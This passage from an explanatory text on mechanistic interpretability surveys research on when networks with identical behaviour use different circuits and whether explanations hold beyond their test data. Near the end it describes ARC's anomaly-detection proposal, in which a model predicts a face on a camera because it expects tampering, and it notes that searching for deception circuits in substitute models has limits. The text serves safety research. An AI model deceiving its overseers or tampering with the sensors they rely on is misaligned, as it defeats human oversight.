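The new network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, exactly the same as the earlier network with h1 and h2. But h1 counts the ones in the input, while g1 is active only on (1,0) and g2 only on (0,1), so nothing in the new network counts. Setting g2 to zero makes the answer for (0,1) wrong, whereas setting h2 to zero makes the answer for (1,1) wrong. An account of the outputs fits both networks equally well, so it can't explain how either of them works. A person chose the constants in both networks, however, and we need experiments to find out whether training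 also produces such differences. The best-known experiments use a kind of arithmetic.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add the numbers 0 to 58 modulo 59. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a similar network does this, and Zhong's team named that algorithm the clock. With 12 numbers instead of 59, it has three steps:

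1. Place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart, and represent each one by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the two angles. This gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
3. Give every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between this direction and c's place on the circle. The highest score, 1, goes to the number at 30°, which is 1.

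The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so the second step requires multiplication: cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B. Attention heads can multiply because they scale the information they move by an amount that depends on the input.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with fixed attention, which gives both numbers equal weight whatever they are. Its heads can only add. The researchers concluded that it uses a different algorithm, which they called the pizza:

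1. Place the numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, it lies at 15° from the centre. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, it lies at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint. Both 15° and 195° become 30°, which is the place of the number 1. Then score the answers as before.

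A network can approximately double an angle t using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t. Two units can compute an absolute value as max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Zhong and colleagues proposed this as one way to do the doubling and found a more complicated version in a trained network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for all possible inputs, which did not show how the units do it.

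The pizza has a weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, as are 9 and 3, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are 2 and 0, and the network cannot tell them apart. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre and get weak scores. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

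clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

The researchers used the formulas to tell the algorithms apart. The clock should give the correct answer the same score for every pair of inputs, while the pizza's score should depend on the difference a − b. They measured how much the correct scores vary among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of their overall variation. This fraction was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also compared the output's sensitivity to each input. The two sensitivities should match in the pizza, which adds the inputs, and generally differ in the clock, which multiplies them. Their average similarity was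 99.4% with fixed attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention. When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and networks with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. The transition was sharp, and it occurred at stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

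The clock and pizza networks give the same answers but different scores. The measure based on a − b uses only the scores, so researchers could tell the networks apart from their behaviour alone, but they had to look inside to learn what each one does.

### One algorithm or two?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, each circle corresponds to one division. A unit tied to a circle is active only when the sum belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on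 that circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the correct answer. The theory predicts that a network needs only a few circles, and that this number grows as the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They compare the two versions to implementations of breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a linked list or a queue.

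In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. They looked at the totals that the units receive before the nonlinear step. In both networks, for the units tied to one circle, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these totals, and the points formed a disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. The supposed clock network therefore had the pizza's structure. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which input pair activates each unit most. They compared the results using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The distance between networks with fixed and ordinary attention was 0.024, smaller than the distance from either to a network that simply adds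 its two inputs (0.097 for fixed attention and 0.124 for ordinary attention). They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Their theorem is weaker evidence than these measurements because it assumes that each first-layer unit receives a wave that depends on a plus a wave that depends on b. This assumption already rules out the clock, which needs products of the two waves. The measurements suggest that the assumption is reasonable for these networks. The differences in scores and sensitivities that Zhong and colleagues recorded remain, but the measurements weaken the case that those differences separate two algorithms.

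Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when a network receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus takes up four directions instead of the disc's two. They count the torus and the disc as one family because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. Someone who wants to know which quantities the first layer holds would count them as two, since the disc has already merged a and b, which the torus keeps separate. Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the algorithm includes, so researchers have to settle that before comparing them.

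### Same accuracy, different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, avoid this dispute by comparing something they can count. They also construct two systems with identical behaviour, including the probabilities of their outputs. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other. Each of its four units is on when an odd number of the other three were on at the previous step, apart from random errors. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with random errors. An experimenter who sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later gets the same statistics from both systems, however many trials they run. Yet the input's influence passes through all three other units in the first system and along a single path in the second. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system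 after about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues prove that every recurrent network can be matched, at any one chosen delay, by a network without feedback that behaves identically.

Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, on running parity. In this task, a network reads a string of bits one at a time and reports after each whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find which units in each network store the parity. The network reads three bits, some of its hidden units are set to the values they would have after three different bits, and the network reads three more. The intervention succeeds if the final answer matches the one the network would give if it had read the replacement bits first. The researchers computed the success rate for every subset of the six units over all 512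 combinations of bits. They define circuit size as the number of units in the smallest subset with a success rate above a threshold, here 0.9. Circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. In ten networks, it changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with attention heads in six language models, again using the indirect object identification task. One model was OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The other five have the same architecture and share one training recipe, differing only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights among other things. For each model, the researchers chose the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Each intervention copied the outputs of the heads in a subset at the last word from a prompt with a different answer, and it succeeded if the model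 then preferred that answer.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success rate of best pair of heads | Success rate of best three heads | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
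| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

In GPT-2 small, the best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time, unlike in the other five models. But GPT-2 small was also trained differently, so the seed cannot be the whole reason. The five seed models are a cleaner comparison. They all need two heads at the 0.9 threshold and differ only at 0.95, where two of them need a third. In one seed model, the number of heads needed at 0.95 went from 2 to 3 and back to 2 during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

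Larger models differ too. He et al. tested seven models trained to follow instructions, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and determined some circuit sizes exactly, taking all the heads into account. Three Qwen2.5 models name a country's capital with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 0.9 threshold, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three.

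### What it costs to tell mechanisms apart

Nobody can try every prompt on a large model, so claims like these rest on samples. Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the best such set has a true success rate μ. Each intervention is like a toss of a biased coin, and the experimenter has to show that the bias is above the threshold τ = 0.9. He and colleagues measure how far the truth is from the nearest case in which the claim would be false:

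D* = μ · ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

They prove that any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least ln(1/α)/D* interventions. With μ = 0.94 and α = 0.05, D* is about 0.0102, so the minimum is 293. If the gap between μ and τ shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02, the minimum rises to about 1,260, and at 0.01 it is about 5,230. The minimum roughly quadruples each time the gap halves, which is the inverse-square law. The procedure that He and colleagues designed also follows this law, using a median of about 1,280, 5,810 and 22,500 interventions at the same three gaps.

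The number of interventions needed to confirm a claim therefore has little to do with how striking the claim sounds. "Two heads are enough" is true of both seed 81 and seed 343 at the 0.9 threshold. Confirming it took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair only just passes. Testing every candidate set on one batch of prompts and taking the best score is unreliable near the threshold. This method accepted claims that missed the threshold by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

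When an experimenter can see only the outputs, as with the recurrent network and its twin, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. With access to the inside, the number of trials needed is finite and even predictable. For the seven larger models, the researchers wrote down 223 claims and predicted how many trials each would take to confirm before running the final tests. They confirmed 220, and 89% of these took a number of trials within the predicted range. Showing that no smaller set would do takes many more. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

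### Is a larger circuit a different algorithm?

A difference in circuit size need not be a difference in algorithm. To see this, split h1 in the first exclusive-or network into two identical copies, each with half of its influence on the output:

output = ½·h1 + ½·h1′ − 2·h2

The network still runs the same counting algorithm. Swapping h1 in the original gave the right label for all 16 pairs of inputs. Swapping only one of the copies gives the right label for 14 pairs, or 87.5%, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so the circuit for the count now has two units instead of one. With a threshold of 0.85, it would still have one.

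The results for running parity fit this reading. He and colleagues looked for the parity of the bits so far in all 30 networks, and in each they found a subset of at most four units that carries it. Swapping all six units would work in any accurate network, because it replaces the network's whole memory, so the test is informative only to the extent that fewer units are enough. Still, it gives no sign that any of the 30 uses something other than parity. The subset sizes alone are compatible with one algorithm that stores a single bit across more or fewer units.

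However, a mechanistic explanation also includes where each step takes place, and the networks differ in this. An explanation that locates the answer in two heads is true of seed 81 but not of GPT-2 small, even if the heads do the same kind of work in both. The paper's title is fair if "mechanism" includes the parts, as it does in the philosophical accounts, and the text mostly claims only that the circuits are different. The objection does not apply to the recurrent network and its twin, because they differ in how the units influence one another and not just in how many carry a variable. But He and colleagues built that pair by hand.

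### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

One could check whether two networks share an algorithm by interpreting both and comparing the results, but this is slow and depends on how each researcher describes what they find. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose to skip the interpretation. They define an interpretation as an algorithm that explains a network, and an implementation of that algorithm as any network it explains. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and two networks are interpretively equivalent if their interpretations are equivalent. It should be possible to detect this equivalence between networks without knowing their interpretations.

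Their test, which they call congruity, compares two networks, A and B:

1. Make a variant of each network by removing or altering parts that play no role in the behaviour. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Compare A's activations with those of its own variant and those of B. The distance between two networks depends on how well a linear map can turn the activations of either one into those of the other. Score 1 if A is at least as close to its variant as to B, and otherwise 0.
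3. Do the same for B, with its own variant and A.
4. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If networks A and B share an interpretation, B is another implementation of it, so A should be closer to its own variant than to B only about half the time. The total s/n is then about 1, and congruity is close to 1. If A and B do not share an interpretation, each should always be closer to its own variant, so the total s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

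Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and low between networks with different ones. It was also higher between more similar algorithms, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

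They then applied it to indirect object identification in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, which earlier studies had found use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B were equivalent by this measure, so researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one. This matters for the objection about size, because Tigges and colleagues had found that larger models use more components for the task even when the interpretation stays the same. Congruity does not depend on the number of components, so a small circuit and a large one can be judged equivalent.

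The evidence from language models is weaker than that from the hand-written models. Language models in the same family also share training data and much of their architecture, and either could make their activations similar even if they run different algorithms. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. The test also requires knowing which parts of a model are unimportant, and in this experiment that information came from circuits that other researchers had already found.

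Sun and Toneva prove bounds on how far apart two interpretations can be, given the distance between the networks' activations. They define the distance between interpretations as the furthest that any implementation of one is from the nearest implementation of the other. Leaving out some error terms, and under assumptions about how closely activations track circuits, the bounds are

(distance between activations) / (L + 1) ≤ distance between interpretations ≤ distance between activations + κ1 + κ2

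Here L limits how quickly activations can change as the circuit changes, and κ1 and κ2 measure how much the implementations of each interpretation differ from one another. A detailed interpretation has few implementations and a small κ, so similar activations are good evidence of similar interpretations. An abstract one, such as the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, allows many different implementations, so similar activations are weaker evidence. The most abstract interpretation is the function that the network computes. Every network with the right outputs implements it, so any two networks that give the same answers are equivalent by definition.

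## Does an explanation hold beyond the dataset it was tested on?

A network and its explanation can agree on one set of inputs and disagree on another. The choice of dataset affects the interventions used in a test as well as the inputs the score is averaged over. The dataset supplies the replacement values for mean ablation, the bases and sources for interchange interventions, and all the replacement activations for causal scrubbing. A score therefore describes how well an explanation does on one distribution, and it can change on another even though the network stays the same.

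The formulas of the small exclusive-or network (h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), output h1 − 2·h2), for example, also accept inputs other than 0 and 1. For (2,0), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. For (2,1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 2, so the output is 3 − 2·2 = −1. The label is 0 for both inputs. The table compares these labels with those that several explanations predict.

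| | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,0) | (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's label | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of non-zero inputs | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the sum odd? | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the number of ones exactly one? | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the sum between 0.5 and 1.5? | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations fit the original data perfectly. "Exclusive-or of non-zero inputs" fails on (2,0), where only one input is non-zero, and "is the sum odd" fails on (2,1), where the sum is 3. The counting explanation also fails on (2,1), which contains a single 1. It had passed all 16 interchange interventions, even when the output number had to match, but every base and source came from the same four inputs, so this test of the network's internals was also limited to the original data.

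The last explanation holds for any two numbers. The output is 0 when their sum is negative, equals the sum when it is between 0 and 1, and equals 2 minus the sum when it is above 1. The output therefore exceeds 0.5 only when the sum is between 0.5 and 1.5.

Networks that agree on the original dataset can also differ on new inputs. The other exclusive-or network, which outputs max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), computes the distance between its inputs. It labels both (2,0) and (2,1) as 1, while the first network labels both as 0.

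### Training data, constructed prompts or all possible inputs

Researchers usually test explanations on the training data (or new samples from the same source), on a narrow set of prompts they construct, or, where they can, on all possible inputs, and each choice supports a different claim.

A test on the training data supports a claim about how the network gets its results on the kind of input it learned from, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. It gives little evidence about other kinds of input. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI researchers should study the training process, connects this to shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in a benchmark but have nothing to do with the task. Some models that judge whether one sentence entails another do well on standard datasets by relying on patterns of syntax, but fail on sentences built to break those patterns.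 On the standard dataset, an explanation that mentions only the real task can fit such a model's answers as well as one that mentions the shortcut. The paper proposes testing explanations on inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. The input (2,0) is such a test for the claim that the small network computes exclusive-or of non-zero inputs.

Constructed prompts let researchers isolate one behaviour. In the indirect object identification task, for example, they can change the names and keep the rest of the sentence. The result applies to prompts of that form, but researchers often describe it as applying to the whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits hold across variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or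 the subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts, then compared it with the circuits for related variants on 200 new prompts each. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the estimated noise.

Researchers compared 136 pairs of task variants across three language models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit transferred to the other variant. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. One task lists objects and boxes and then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in one direction might only mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the 7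 pairs with no transfer are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. But the 86 pairs with one-way transfer also matter to anyone who wants to make a claim about a whole task after testing a circuit on one variant.

An explanation that holds on every possible input can be stated without reference to a dataset. Checking every input is feasible for modular addition with 59 numbers, which has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, but not for language models, even on very narrow tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task in which each prompt contains 16 different words from a list of 703, which allows about 3 × 10^45 prompts. An explanation that covers every input may also be less useful than a narrower one. "Is the sum between 0.5 and 1.5?" describes the small network on all inputs, but someone who only gives it zeros and ones learns more from "exclusive-or", as long as they remember that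 it applies only to those inputs.

### Neurons that seem to change their meaning

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning that an explanation of a single neuron may not hold beyond the dataset it was tested on. The researchers used a common method: they ran many sentences through BERT, found the ten that activated a neuron most strongly, and looked for what those ten had in common. They did this with four datasets, 624,712 sentences in all, from the question site Quora, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and online novels.

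On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering data, it was most active for sentences that begin with a date and report an event. In the novels, it was most active for sentences in which a character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but would have been wrong to apply it generally.

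To measure how common this was, the study had pairs of annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activations or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top activations for neurons but in only 4 of 29 randomly selected sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top activations for random directions in activation space, even though nobody had reason to think those directions were meaningful. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

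The researchers explain this mainly by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, where sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to share a topic, and in another dataset different sentences lie furthest along that direction. The researchers also found that annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

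Some directions had a more stable relationship with the text. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30% of the neuron–word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so a few of the relationships appear to be general. The study did not intervene on any neuron, so its results apply most directly to explanations based on examples of strong activation.

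### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Many explanations describe a simplified version of a network. A researcher might reduce activations from hundreds of dimensions to the few dimensions that vary most, interpret those, and assume that the full network works the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this assumption by running the simplified versions as models.

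They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 places after their matching opening brackets. Their accuracy was perfect on new sequences with familiar structures, almost perfect on unseen structures, and about 75% on sequences with deeper nesting.

The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which looks for the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each position it can attend to (the keys), and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In one simplification, they kept only the directions in which the keys and queries of 1,000 training sequences varied most. In another, they grouped these vectors into clusters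 and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. A third used no data and gave all the attention to the best match instead of spreading it.

The first simplified model, with only four dimensions, matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar structures. On unseen structures it deviated considerably, although the original was still almost perfect. A version with eight dimensions failed at bracket depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The researchers' analysis suggests that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original used on unfamiliar sequences.

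The third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who relied on it would have expected the network to succeed on some sequences where it failed. Such errors are more dangerous if the explanation is meant to predict failures.

A similar gap appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because local context gives more clues in real code. The researchers think fitting the simplification to more varied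 data might help in some cases, but it could still miss features that are weakly represented yet important on unfamiliar inputs. Their models were still small, and they simplified one component at a time.

The same question applies to newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a substitute built this way may contain features and circuits that the original model lacks. Finding no circuit for deception in the substitute doesn't establish that the original has none. The paper suggests using interchange interventions to test whether the two match and to train substitutes that match better, but the test would still use a particular set of inputs.

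### Common words and rare words

When a circuit changes with the data, the network may have switched to another mechanism, or the search may have picked out different connections for the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested which was the case by keeping the task fixed and varying how common the words are. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten filler words and the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target word next.

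The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text and matched the bands for word length. They added a control condition that mixes the bands according to natural frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three new sets of prompts per condition and searched for a circuit using each set, which gave the 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests the model's connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the one it has on a corrupted prompt, in which the five repeated words are random, and permanently removes the connection if the output changes by less than a fixed threshold.

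Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, where overlap is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In every model, the difference was larger than sampling error would explain. In the four larger models, rare words also produced larger circuits. In the largest model, the circuits for rare words contained 3.2% of the connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. One might conclude from this that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism.

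To test that, the researchers did the following for each band:

1. Start with the core, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions.
2. Add the connections that appear only in this band's circuit.
3. Measure how much accuracy improves on prompts from this band and on prompts from the other conditions.

They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same band

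They did the same for the control condition. If the added connections were specialised for rare words, they should help much less with common words, and transfer efficiency should be far below 100%.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain in accuracy, same band | Gain in accuracy, other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
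| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much in other conditions as in their own, while the same number of random connections added only 0.01 to 0.03. The specialised connections were also unstable, as 87 to 93% appeared in only one of the three searches for their condition. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

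The researchers also ran interchange interventions at the last word of the prompt, without using the circuits, taking the base from one band and the source from another. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 94% for every pair of bands, and the average IIA for swaps between bands was within 0.004 of the average for swaps within a band.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first word of the prompt determines whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts. When the researchers applied the same procedure to these six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −6%. The procedure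 therefore does not always find a single mechanism, though a separation this clear is easier to detect than a subtle one.

The conclusion is well supported for this copying task, with some limits. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands had 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands had only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The mechanism may be the same, but circuits found on common words leave out some connections that matter for rare ones. The method also either includes or excludes each connection for the whole prompt, so it cannot detect when bands use the same connection at different positions. Frequency did affect the models, which reached their final answer in later layers when the words were rare. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found high transfer efficiency (94 to 99%), but rare words did not consistently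 produce larger circuits.

These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the steps of a copying task, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first, or rephrasing the sentence, might. Whether an explanation still holds after the data changes depends on how the change affects the computation, and overlap between circuits is a poor guide to this.

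Replacing a few examples in a dataset with equivalent ones can change which circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a procedure whose circuit provably stays the same if the dataset changes by no more than a set number of edits. This makes the choice of circuit less arbitrary, and the paper also reports better results on unfamiliar data, but the proof covers only datasets close to the original.

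### What an average can hide

An explanation can score well on its own dataset and still be wrong on rare inputs. Suppose the small network receives (1,1) only once in a thousand inputs. The explanation "it computes inclusive *or*" then correctly predicts 99.9% of the network's labels, and h1 alone, with h2 held at its average of 0.001, is a circuit with the same accuracy. The input (1,1) is the only one on which inclusive and exclusive *or* differ. A random test set of 200 inputs has an 18% chance of including it, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 inputs.

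The circuits for indirect object identification reproduce GPT-2's correct answers but few of its rare mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that a circuit should have to reproduce a model's exact errors, as a necessary but not sufficient test. Scoring successes and failures separately keeps the many successes from hiding the few failures, but it works only for rare behaviours that researchers know to look for and can sort into their own group.

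A high average score also does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism, because the circuit may combine two that the model uses on different parts of the dataset. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on an equal mix of arithmetic prompts and prompts about objects in boxes. Its faithfulness score was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. They also found a circuit for each task separately. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.60 on boxes but 0.12 on arithmetic. Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in the separate ones, with 28% in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit.

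The search for a circuit also averages over all the examples. It scores each connection by its mean importance, so it may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. Rai and colleagues instead grouped the examples by which connections matter for each one, then found a circuit for each group. In all seven cases where neither circuit had transferred, examples of the two variants mostly fell into different groups. For subtler differences, the method was not consistently better than grouping the examples at random.

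### The same output for the same reason

Averaging over a dataset cannot help with a behaviour that the dataset does not contain. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center discusses such a case in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* Suppose an AI model often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on a camera. It may do so because it expects a person to stand in front of the camera, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. The prediction is the same either way, but anyone who uses the camera to check that people are safe needs to know which reason applies.

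If all the faces in the data came from real people, an explanation such as "the model predicts a face when the camera will show one" fits perfectly but is useless for detecting tampering. A useful explanation has to be specific enough to separate faces caused by real people from faces caused by tampering before any example of tampering is available. ARC plans to define formally what counts as an explanation, find explanations that are specific enough, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason given by the explanation already found. If it doesn't, the instance is an anomaly, even if the output looks normal.

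Christiano illustrates this with a deliberately oversimplified example in which one neuron represents the model's belief that a person is present. Researchers would verify that the neuron fires when a person is likely to be present and that its firing leads the model to predict a face. If the model then predicted a face while the neuron was off, the usual explanation would not cover that prediction. He doesn't expect to find such a neuron, but he thinks the same reasoning applies if the belief is spread over many activations in a more complicated way. The explanation doesn't have to be short or understandable to people, as long as a program can use it for the check.

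We can check this by hand in the small network. It labels both (0,0) and (1,1) as 0, but h2 cancels h1 only for (1,1), so setting h2 to zero changes only that label. The network also labels the new input (2,0) as 0, and setting h2 to zero changes that label to 1, so the reason is again cancellation. The explanation "It gives 0 when the inputs agree" fits the original data perfectly but is too vague to classify this input.

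The input (2,0) produces h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, the same values as (1,1), so nothing after the first layer can distinguish the two. If a model gave real faces and tampered cameras the same activations, no check on those activations could tell them apart. Christiano hopes that a model able to predict the consequences of tampering in detail also contains what is needed to recognise it. He splits this hope into two conjectures. The first is that researchers can efficiently find a way to tell the two cases apart, and the second is that they can efficiently find explanations specific enough to do so. If the first is false, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train a detector. When he wrote, he knew of no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case, and of no convincing counterexample.

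## Can the network be its own explanation?

If an explanation may be long and unreadable, the network itself could count as one. Someone could present the weights, say that the algorithm is exactly this arithmetic, and match every step to the unit that performs it, all correctly. Most people would still feel that their question had not been answered, but the explanation would pass the formal tests.

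### Two explanations that always pass

For the first exclusive-or network, the restated algorithm is

a = max(0, x1 + x2)

b = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = a − 2·b, with the label 1 if this exceeds 0.5

and the explanation places a in h1 and b in h2. The circuit is the whole network, so its error is zero. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, for output numbers as well as labels, because a swap in the algorithm and the matching swap in the network are the same calculation. Causal scrubbing replaces h1 only with activations from inputs on which a has the same value. But a is h1, so every replacement equals the number it replaces, and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The same recipe works for every network, including those that nobody has studied, so a perfect score is not in itself a sign of understanding.

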